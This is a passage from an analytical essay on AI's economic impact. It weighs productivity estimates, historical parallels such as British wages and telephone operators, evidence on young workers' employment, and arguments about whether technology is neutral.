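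| The first three changes together | 6.7% |

The 23 percent is the most doubtful input. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Firms that use computer vision often have to pay for a system built for one job, such as checking the quality of ingredients in a bakery, whereas the cost of a language model is spread over many jobs because the same model can draft letters, summarise contracts and write code. But even if every exposed task were worth automating, the gain would be below 0.3 points a year. For the estimate to match the computer's contribution, several inputs would have to change by a large amount at once.

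### Larger estimates from the same formula

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did change several inputs in a 2024 reply. Using Acemoglu's framework and their own reading of the evidence, they estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. The median is ten times Acemoglu's figure and close to the 0.65 points a year in the last row of the table. They also estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it repeated the waves of growth that followed electricity and computers. This roughly agrees with the upper half of their other range, but it assumes that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and computers.

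In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, estimated that existing models would raise American labour productivity by 1.8 percent a year over ten years. TIME reported the corresponding gain in total factor productivity as 1.1 percent a year, about seventeen times Acemoglu's figure. Labour productivity rises more than total factor productivity if firms buy enough new equipment to keep pace with the gain. The increase is then the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income, which is about 0.6, and 1.1 / 0.6 is about 1.8.

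The figure is high mainly because of the time saving assumed for each task. Anthropic had Claude estimate from its own conversations how long each task would have taken a person without help. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic's research institute, puts the implied gain at 1.6 in natural logarithms, which makes people about five times as productive, a time saving of 80 percent. Anthropic warned that the method might overstate the effect. On the other hand, the estimate assumed that models would not improve for ten years, which few people expect.

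The history of electricity suggests a more basic objection to all these calculations, which is that they add up savings on tasks as people do them today. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply on an online forum, stresses that Acemoglu's own list of ways AI could raise productivity also includes entirely new tasks. An economist who made such an estimate in the 1890s, when group drive saved factories less than 1 percent of their costs, would have missed the later gains from unit drive, as well as the radio and the refrigerator. But not every technology has a second stage like this, as the laser shows.

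### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation of why a powerful technology may at first seem to lower productivity. Before firms benefit from the technology, they have to redesign their procedures, train staff and adapt software. Official statistics include the cost of these complementary investments but omit much of the lasting value they create, because firms don't sell the results, such as a redesigned procedure.

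A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year. For three years it moves 4 percent of its workers and machines from ordinary production to redesigning how people work. Measured output falls to 96, so measured productivity falls by 4 percent, though everyone is as productive as before. The new procedures take 12 units of forgone output to create. In the fourth year everyone returns to ordinary production, and the procedures add 15 percent of that amount, or 1.8 units, to output. Measured output rises from 96 to 101.8, or 6 percent. Because the economy has no new workers or machines, statisticians attribute the whole rise to total factor productivity. But 4 units of it come from workers and machines resuming ordinary production, and the other 1.8 are the return on an investment that the statisticians never counted.

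Measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, in a J-shaped curve. "The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level after adjusting for intangible investments, with particularly large effects from software.

Either a J-curve or a weak technology could explain disappointing growth figures, so anyone who appeals to the J-curve should be able to point to the hidden investment. Unmeasured investment causes growth to be understated only to the extent that it rises faster than output. If it stays at 4 percent of output, measured output is too low every year, but its growth rate is about right. For one percentage point of growth to be hidden, unmeasured investment must therefore increase by about 1 percent of GDP. If that investment consists entirely of employees' time and labour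 earns 60 percent of income, about 1.7 percent of all paid hours must move to redesign and training. For a point to be hidden every year for five years, the total must reach about 8 percent of paid hours, which would be hard to miss in a survey of how employees spend their time.

Data on individual firms would help too. In a J-curve, the firms that reorganised first should be the first to recover and should then pull ahead of similar firms that started later. If AI does little to raise productivity, early adopters will have reorganised without getting ahead. Researchers would need to compare firms with similar records before they adopted AI, because well-run firms tend to adopt early and would probably have grown faster anyway. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred hidden investment from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for useful procedures even when statisticians don't count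 them. Share prices are harder to use as evidence for AI, because a high price may also reflect expectations that are never met.

### The productivity figures and Frey's verification tax

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks this figure overstates AI's effect. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. It shows growth of 0.2 percent over a year.

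It makes sense to adjust productivity growth for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. When orders pick up, a factory may run its machines for longer and its staff may take fewer breaks. Output rises without more workers or machines, so productivity seems to improve, but the gain disappears when orders fall. If measured productivity grows by 1.2 percent and more intensive use accounts for 1 percentage point, only 0.2 points are lasting improvement.

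But the 1.8 and 0.2 percent figures cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of this adjustment. The first is one quarter's growth, about 0.45 percent, expressed as an annual rate, while the second is growth over a full year. Frey describes both as labour productivity, but the series he links to is the bank's index of total factor productivity, which a boom in data centres doesn't necessarily raise. The bank also has to infer effort from other statistics, since nobody records it directly. The low figure is evidence against a large effect of AI so far, but a year of such data can't show whether AI is a weak technology or is at the bottom of a J-curve.

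Frey's main argument doesn't depend on these figures. Computers, he writes, sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could trust the result. A spreadsheet given wrong numbers will produce a wrong total, but it will add them correctly. AI produces text and code that may be plausible but wrong, so an expert has to check them. He calls this checking the "verification tax". In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which opposing lawyers found before the firm did.

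Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief. AI cuts the drafting to two hours, a saving of 80 percent, as in Anthropic's estimate. If checking the draft takes another five hours, the saving falls to 30 percent, close to the 27 percent in Acemoglu's formula. If checking takes nine hours, the lawyer would have been quicker without AI. Differences in checking time could explain much of the gap between the high and low estimates.

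Frey cites two experiments. A field study of customer support found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent, with the largest gains for novices. A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI on software projects they knew well. Frey attributes the difference to how easily people can judge the output. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since then, so the trial's result is a poor guide to how AI affects programming today.

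Better models should also reduce the time people spend checking AI's work. If a mistake takes 100 hours to fix and one draft in ten contains one, an unchecked draft needs an average of ten hours of repairs, so a five-hour check that catches every mistake is worthwhile. If only one draft in 100 contains a mistake, the average falls to one hour, and the same check takes four hours more than it saves. Programmers can also run automatic tests. But a court or a medical regulator may insist that a named person check everything, however rare mistakes become, and Frey expects such institutions to change much more slowly than the models. He was no more optimistic in November 2026, when he advised against expecting miracles from AI in an interview with *MoneyWeek* (Partridge, 2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*).

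Frey also overstates the contrast with computers. People had to learn which websites to trust, and firms spent years reorganising around computers before the productivity surge of the late 1990s. Frey has identified a drawback that earlier office technology mostly lacked, but researchers would need to measure whether it outweighs the benefit of the larger range of tasks that AI can do.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

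In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the American economy, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. The scenarios start from the same multiplication that Acemoglu used and add the supply of capital, the movement of workers between occupations, and research.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
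| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work on tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the final year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

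In the model, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. In the extreme scenario, it rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 percent a year. News reports mostly quote the last row, which covers only the final twelve months of that period.

The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. They took the starting values partly from data on Claude use and the Census Bureau's survey of firms, but chose the values for 2030 themselves. Readers can enter their own values in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, so it helps that anyone can see which assumptions produce the extreme result.

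In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent. This is the product of labour's share of income (60 percent), the share of tasks affected (30 percent), the rate of use (40 percent) and a gain of 0.45 in logarithms, which comes to 0.032. GDP rises by 8 percent because AI also makes equipment more profitable, so firms install more of it. The capital stock grows by 13.8 percent, which adds more than 5 of the 8 points when weighted by capital's share of about 42 percent in the growth-accounting formula. Slightly higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

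The results therefore depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital, which Korinek and colleagues had to assume. In their main version, a 1 percent rise in the rental price of equipment increases its supply by 3 percent, and GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than without AI. If supply increased by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher. If unlimited capital were available at an unchanged price, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

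The scenarios also require AI to spread very fast. If the rate of use follows the logistic curve from the previous section, as the model assumes, going from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 20, 40 or 60 percent in 2030 implies a rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 19, 9 or 6 years, respectively. Electric motors took more than 35 years to make the same rise in factories, so AI spreads faster than they did even in the modest scenario, and about six times as fast in the extreme one. Software may well spread faster than motors, but the six-year figure needs separate evidence to support it. Research contributes little to these results. In the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because the model leaves out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

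Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compares the modest scenario to the internet and the substantial scenario to the internet and electricity arriving together, and describes the extreme scenario as unprecedented. The table of past contributions supports these descriptions only in part. In its final year, the modest scenario adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, about as much as steam at its peak and far less than computers added in the late 1990s. The substantial scenario adds 3.4 points, somewhat more than the peak contributions of computers and electricity combined, so its comparison is reasonable for that year. The extreme scenario adds over 13 points, far more than any contribution in the table.

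Korinek and colleagues note that the scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so today's figures are consistent with all of them. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expects AI to improve very fast but to enter the economy more slowly than people think. In the model, that means a large share of tasks affected, a large gain on each, and a low rate of use. Multiplying the extreme scenario's share of tasks and gain per task by the modest scenario's 20 percent rate of use gives a productivity gain of about 5 percent instead of 14.

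### Coyle's objection

The economist Diane Coyle objects in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 3 December 2026) that the scenarios, like most economic studies of AI, deal only with what the economy could supply. She argues that growth also depends on what people want, and that a problem stops being a source of growth once technology has solved it. Printing transformed Europe but now makes up 0.5 percent of British GDP, although a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have expected it to drive the economy from then on. Electricity generation makes up about 2 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink too as its products become cheap, while more of the value shifts to human relationships and trust.

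The model already includes part of this argument. In it, tasks complement one another, so when one becomes cheap, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work on tasks, and labour makes up 60 percent of total costs, so the tasks AI does accounted for 18 percent of costs before AI. Suppose their cost falls by 90 percent. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and colleagues assume, total output from the same resources rises by about 30 percent, and the tasks' share of spending drops to 6.5 percent. A second fall of 90 percent raises output by less than 10 percent and leaves a share of about 2 percent, the same as electricity's today. If the tasks became free, output would be 49 percent higher than at the start and would rise further only if AI took on more tasks.

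This supports Coyle's view of the long run, but it is a weak objection to the scenarios, which end in 2030. Even in the extreme one, the cost of these tasks falls by only 55 percent, so the gains are still far from the limit. Her point about demand applies sooner. The model assumes that everything the economy can produce is sold, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how people who lose their jobs may spend less, causing further job losses. Unemployment is 12 percent in the extreme scenario, so this omission could make its growth rate much too high.

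## Estimating who gains and who loses

Even an accurate forecast of output does not show who will receive it. Over two centuries, new technologies in rich countries have created at least as many jobs in total as they destroyed, as the record British employment rate cited by Niemietz suggests. Optimists usually infer that AI will do the same. But most adults need an income, so over several generations most of them find some kind of work, whether it is better or worse than the work that disappeared. A high employment rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the new work pays.

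The inference also depends on a causal link between the loss of old work and the creation of new work. The economist Wassily Leontief pointed out in the 1980s that no such link protected horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses because railway passengers and freight needed transport to and from the station. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1915 but about 3 million in 1960.

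### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, have built a model that makes the link explicit. It divides production into tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. A new technology then changes the demand for labour in three ways. Machines take over some tasks (displacement). Production becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). And new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the simplest version, where every task receives the same share of spending:

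average wage = share of tasks that people do × output per worker

Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and machines take over a tenth of those, which leaves people with 54 percent. If this raises output per worker by 2 percent, the average wage changes by a factor of 0.54/0.60 × 1.02, a fall of about 8 percent. Without new tasks for people, output per worker would have to rise by 11 percent to prevent the fall. With a rise of only 2 percent, new tasks would have to replace four-fifths of those that people lost. The average wage therefore falls most when machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, because output per worker then rises least.

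Researchers can estimate displacement from lists of tasks that AI can do, and the productivity effect from measured savings, although such estimates vary widely. They cannot estimate the effect of new tasks in the same way, because nobody can list tasks that do not exist yet. David Autor and colleagues found in 2024 that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, most of which a forecaster in 1940 could not have named.

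The creation of new tasks has not always kept pace with automation. In "Automation and New Tasks" (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement by automation reduced demand for American labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, so anything else that lowered the share, such as weaker competition between firms, could be mistaken for displacement. Still, the optimists' inference relies on new tasks offsetting displacement, and they may have stopped doing so fully before generative AI existed. People got the new tasks in the past because machines could not do them, and AI that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would weaken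 that advantage.

### British wages between 1780 and 1840

Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

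Both numbers are disputed. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated output growth from the same sources and got 39 percent. He also points out that the 12 percent comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index, whereas Allen combined his own cost-of-living index with Feinstein's money wages. Gregory Clark, and Jane Humphries with Jacob Weisdorf, have since published much more favourable wage series.

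| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's money wages with Allen's cost of living | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |

Clark's figures show no lag over the period as a whole. But neither Allen nor Crafts considers Clark's series an improvement, and Allen finds a pause even in Clark's data, though a weaker one. The best-supported comparison is therefore 18 percent against 39 percent, a smaller lag than most writers on AI quote.

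Crafts also denies that profits grew at the expense of wages. Suppose a weaver's pay stays at £30 a year while the price of cloth falls by 10 percent and the price of food stays the same. The weaver can buy no more food, but the employer has to sell 11 percent more cloth to pay him. British wages, measured in the goods workers produced, roughly kept up with output. Crafts calculates that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas in Allen's data it fell to 44.4 percent. The share going to profits did grow, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

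Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. The new machines and the towns that grew up around them required heavy investment, and because machines and workers could seldom replace each other, growth required more of both. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, so the investment had to come from profits and rents. By the middle of the century, enough capital had built up for wages to rise along with output.

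When Allen ran his model without population growth, the lag in wages nearly vanished. *When Did Growth Begin?*, which estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, likewise attributes stagnant wages to rapid population growth. Crafts adds that under pre-industrial conditions, this growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, which makes the actual rise of 12 percent since 1770 a good result. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

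The British record shows that living standards can lag behind output for two generations, but it is weaker evidence that this happened because machines replaced people. A shortage of capital could recur with AI, which needs enormous data centres, but the later recovery in wages may not. In Allen's account, extra capital eventually raised wages because it needed workers to operate it. If AI does whole jobs by itself, extra capital may instead increase the competition workers face.

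### Hand-loom weavers and telephone operators

National averages do not show who lost most. George Wood estimated that Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in both 1820 and 1830, but only 43,000 in 1850 and a few thousand in the early 1860s. Their earnings had already fallen from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8 shillings in 1820.

Handloom weavers' earnings had already collapsed by the time power looms did most of the weaving. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with 100,000 in 1833. Mechanised spinning had made yarn cheap and weaving profitable, plain weaving was easy to learn, and people kept joining the trade after the good years had ended. The power loom then eliminated an occupation that was already poor. The factories mostly hired women and teenagers to tend the new looms, so few of the older men moved into the jobs that replaced theirs.

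Weaving employed more people in some places after mechanisation. The economist James Bessen calculates that machines removed 98 percent of the labour from a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, and that the number of factory weavers grew. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, production had to grow more than fiftyfold for employment to rise, and it did because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. Demand for bookkeeping or tax returns may not grow nearly as much if AI makes them cheaper.

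The evidence on telephone operators is much better, because researchers can follow individual women. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women, but between 1920 and 1940 the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the national network. Cities switched over at different times, so in *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could compare those that had automated with those that had not. Women often changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to help trace them from one census to the next.

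Automation destroyed most of the operators' jobs. Ten years later, women who had been operators at the time were more likely than others to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been. They became clerks and typists or went into restaurants and other services, and some took new kinds of jobs. Looking only at the employment rate of young women would therefore miss the harm to women who were already operators.

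Two features of the telephone operators' case may not carry over to AI. First, the next cohort found clerical work, which is now among the work most exposed to language models. Second, the change was slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce, took nearly a century to automate the job.

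### Bargaining power and the direction of technology

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from technology only if firms use it to create new tasks, not merely to replace people, and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the profit. They criticise the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". They see neither condition in early industrial Britain, where the law restricted unions and few working men could vote. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and new industries created skilled jobs, while unions and the vote gave workers more power. They attribute shared growth in post-war America to the same two conditions, and rising inequality after about 1980 to their breakdown.

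For AI, they recommend stronger unions, public money for technology that helps workers, and a tax system that stops favouring machines. For example, if taxes add 25 percent to the cost of a worker and 5 percent to the cost of a machine, a firm will replace a worker who earns $100 with a machine that costs $115, because the machine is about $4 cheaper after tax. The firm saves money even though production now costs society more.

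The British evidence fits this argument only in part. Allen's model reproduces both the lag and the recovery without including unions. It also has the recovery under way between 1830 and 1860, with real wages growing by 0.86 percent a year. Most urban working men didn't get the vote until 1867, and unions didn't gain secure legal status until 1871. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income never fell, there is less for bargaining power to explain. But Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so its fit in the years between doesn't rule out other causes.

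Critics also doubt that governments can steer technology towards new tasks. In 1800 it would have been hard to classify the power loom as good or bad for labour, because it impoverished one group of weavers and employed another. This objection applies to subsidies for particular inventions, but less to taxing workers and machines equally, which does not require anyone to pick the right invention.

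### Which countries gain

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the history of technology to competition between states. He argues that a state gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, and that inventing it first or dominating a new industry matters less. In his view, a state needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses.

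He argues that Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution came from its many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery, and that French science was at least as good. Around 1900, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and training mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms in other industries used computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to program them. By this reasoning, a country with a slightly worse AI model in every hospital and factory would gain more than one with the best model and few users.

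Ding's argument rests on only three cases, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials. Field's complaint about hindsight could also apply to Ding's choice of which technologies mattered. Ding assumes, too, that a country gains little from its lead in a technology before others can copy it, which would be wrong if a state could turn a brief lead in AI into a military advantage. And a country's gains may not reach its workers soon. Britain was pulling ahead of its rivals during the decades when its wages lagged.

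### AI and young workers

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and divide occupations into fifths by their exposure to language models, using task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed fifths is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4 percent.

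Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, and have not dismissed more of them. The opposite happened with telephone operators, where the women already in the job suffered and the next cohort found other work. So far, some of today's young people have also found other work. Exposed occupations employed 57 percent of young workers at the start, so an 11 percent fall there removed about 6 percent of young workers' jobs. Growth in other occupations replaced about 4 percent, leaving a loss of roughly 2 percent.

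Critics disputed the first version of the study as soon as it came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). They noted that interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, remote work had spread, and the pandemic had disrupted education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect, using a sample of firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in job growth for ages 22–25, most exposed fifth against least exposed |
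|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work, from job adverts | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for the share of graduates changes the estimate most, but the result is hard to interpret. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect along with any effect of the pandemic, so the figures of 18 and 9 points are best treated as a range. A return to normal after the pandemic explains less, because exposed occupations gained 13 points relative to the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost 30, leaving them 17 points below where they began.

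The gap between the most and least exposed fifths may be this large only among ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but diverge on education, health and public administration.

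Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they argue that the decline is mistakenly linked to AI because the jobs exposed to AI are also the ones that people can do from home. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming stresses that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. AI therefore cannot have started the decline, just as the power loom cannot have started the fall in weavers' earnings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found a decline linked to AI, so the disagreement seems to come from the data. Deming also suggests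 that remote work made junior jobs easier to hand to AI, in which case both may have contributed to the decline.

European results are mixed too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute in Munich found 14 percent fewer Germans aged 20 to 24 in full-time jobs in highly exposed occupations than in 2022 (about 239,000, down from 279,000). The institute warns that demographic change and longer training may have contributed. Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Between 2022 and 2025, the rate at which people under 30 started new jobs fell by about 11 percent, from 17.9 to 15.9 percent, while the rate for those aged 30 to 49 fell by about 13 percent. However, Eurofound's younger group includes people up to 29, and the American gap is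 concentrated below 26.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records. In a 2025 paper, they ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent from chatbots on earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before firms had capable AI agents, so the result shows that early chatbots had little average effect on earnings or hours but does not rule out a later effect.

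### Evidence that would show displacement

Researchers would have to follow the same people for about ten years to find out whether AI is affecting today's workers as automation affected the telephone operators. The pattern would match if employees of firms that adopt AI left more often than similar employees elsewhere and then ended up in worse-paid work or none. In the payroll data so far, departures have instead fallen among young workers in both exposed and unexposed jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

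To judge whether AI has done young people lasting harm, researchers can compare what those who missed an office job in 2025 earn at 35 with what earlier cohorts earned at that age. If they found equally good work elsewhere, the harm did not last. If they did not, the damage would be worse than in the telephone case, because it would fall on every new cohort until new tasks appeared.

Differences in when firms adopted AI would help separate its effects from other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify individual firms, so they compared states. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 19 percent in the states that used Anthropic's Claude most, and by less in the states that used it least, but states differ in many other ways. Comparing firms that adopted AI at different dates, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, would be closer to the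 test that AT&T's cities provided.

If pay lagged behind output as it once did in Britain, the lag would show up in pay across the whole economy. If American output per hour keeps growing by 2.2 percent a year, it will be 24 percent higher after ten years. Over that decade, real pay would rise by only about 6 percent if it lagged as in Allen's original figures, or by about 11 percent if it lagged as in the better-supported figures. Economists would need to adjust pay for both the cost of living and the prices of what firms sell, since only the second adjustment shows whether the income workers missed out on went to profits.

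## The claim that a technology's effects depend on how people use it

Acemoglu and Johnson's advice on unions and taxes relies on people being able to change who gains from a technology. Few would deny that they can to some extent. The use claim is the stronger claim that a technology's effects depend mainly on how people use it. According to the sociologist Bruno Latour (2022), people for many years thought it common sense that technical objects are neutral and take whatever shape people give them. The American gun lobby's slogan for this idea is "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", which mixes a moral claim with claims about causes and laws.

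### Three versions of the claim

In the moral version of the claim, artefacts carry no values, so only people and their actions can be good or bad. In the causal version, differences in a technology's effects between places come mostly from its users and from institutions such as laws, firms and schools. In the policy version, rules should govern how people use a technology, not the technology itself.

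People often slide from one version to another. *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the National Rifle Association calls guns innocent means and then rejects gun control. But each version can be true while the other two are false:

- **Only the moral version:** For decades, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. A lead compound has no values. Yet the exhaust harmed children's brains however well people drove, and no traffic law could have prevented it, so governments had to ban the additive.
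- **Only the causal version:** Some phone apps secretly report where the phone's owner is. If any artefact carries values, these do. The harm still depends on who installs the app and on whose phone. A government may nonetheless ban its sale, because victims seldom find out and so cannot complain about its use.
- **Only the policy version:** Manufacturers designed cigarettes to keep people smoking, and cigarettes damage lungs in every country. Someone who fears a black market can still prefer rules on who smokes and where to a ban on the product.

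The causal version also depends on what one compares. Suppose a country with strict traffic laws has 3 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, and a country with the same cars but lax laws has 12. Laws and drivers account for the whole difference. But without cars both countries would have almost no road deaths, so cars account for nearly all the deaths in each. Someone who studies only places that already have a technology will always find that use explains the differences, since nothing else varies.

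Two replies to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" dispute its claim about causation without addressing moral responsibility. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* points out that people have also killed with pillows, but that guns are much more biased towards killing. An ethics essay from Santa Clara University accepts that people do the killing, but adds that owning a gun can change their habits and, through them, their inclinations. If so, the technology partly shapes its user, and we cannot cleanly separate the user's contribution to the outcome from the technology's.

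### The claim about AI

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as code that people build, own, use and control, and dismissed the fear that it might turn on them. People also made and owned leaded petrol and controlled its supply, so his description does not settle what AI will do. Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more careful in 2025, saying that technology has no agency of its own "at least so far", and that humans perform all the actions that produce its effects.

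Andrew Ng defended the policy version of this claim in 2024, when California was considering a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic misuse. The governor later vetoed it. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate these applications rather than the motor. His comparison is convincing if bombs are easy to regulate and motors add little to the danger. It would fail for a bomb ingredient that is essential and hard to obtain, which is why governments control enriched uranium.

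People can oppose regulation without accepting any version of the use claim. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), Ball, who used to work in the White House, told 80,000 Hours that he takes the threat of AI in bioweapons research seriously, but that democratic governments are meant to react to problems after they appear, which is an argument about the timing of regulation. Opponents of regulation can also start from the opposite belief, that nobody can stop technology. Dotson (2015) connects that belief with the call for "permissionless innovation", which would let companies launch products without asking anyone first.

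### Whether artefacts carry values

Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, gives the fullest defence of the moral version. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. He argues that only people can hold values, because only people can endorse anything. Someone who inspects a bridge or its plans will find concrete and measurements but no values. Pitt grants that values guide every design decision. But he argues that so many people make these decisions that, even if an artefact could hold values, it would hold too many for the idea to be informative.

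The Society Pages (2012) argues that the neutrality slogan deflects moral, legal and political accountability. People often use it that way, but Pitt's argument that all values are in people implies that engineers and executives are as answerable for their decisions as users are for theirs.

Boaz Miller replied to Pitt in 2021 that researchers can identify values in artefacts by studying their material properties, and that this is more than a figure of speech because artefacts outlast their makers. An armrest in the middle of a park bench stops people from sleeping there long after the official who ordered it has retired. Miller concludes that developers are under moral constraints about what they build. But the bench's material properties show only that nobody can lie down on it, not whether the official wanted to drive away the homeless or help elderly people stand up. Researchers need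 records of why the city chose the bench to determine the motive.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law, from 1986, is "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." His example was the insecticide DDT, which harmed wildlife in rich countries and saved a great many people from malaria in India. The balance of effects differed because the places differed, as the causal version of the claim predicts. But DDT persisted in the soil and in animals' bodies everywhere, regardless of what farmers or health officials intended.

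### The Long Island bridges

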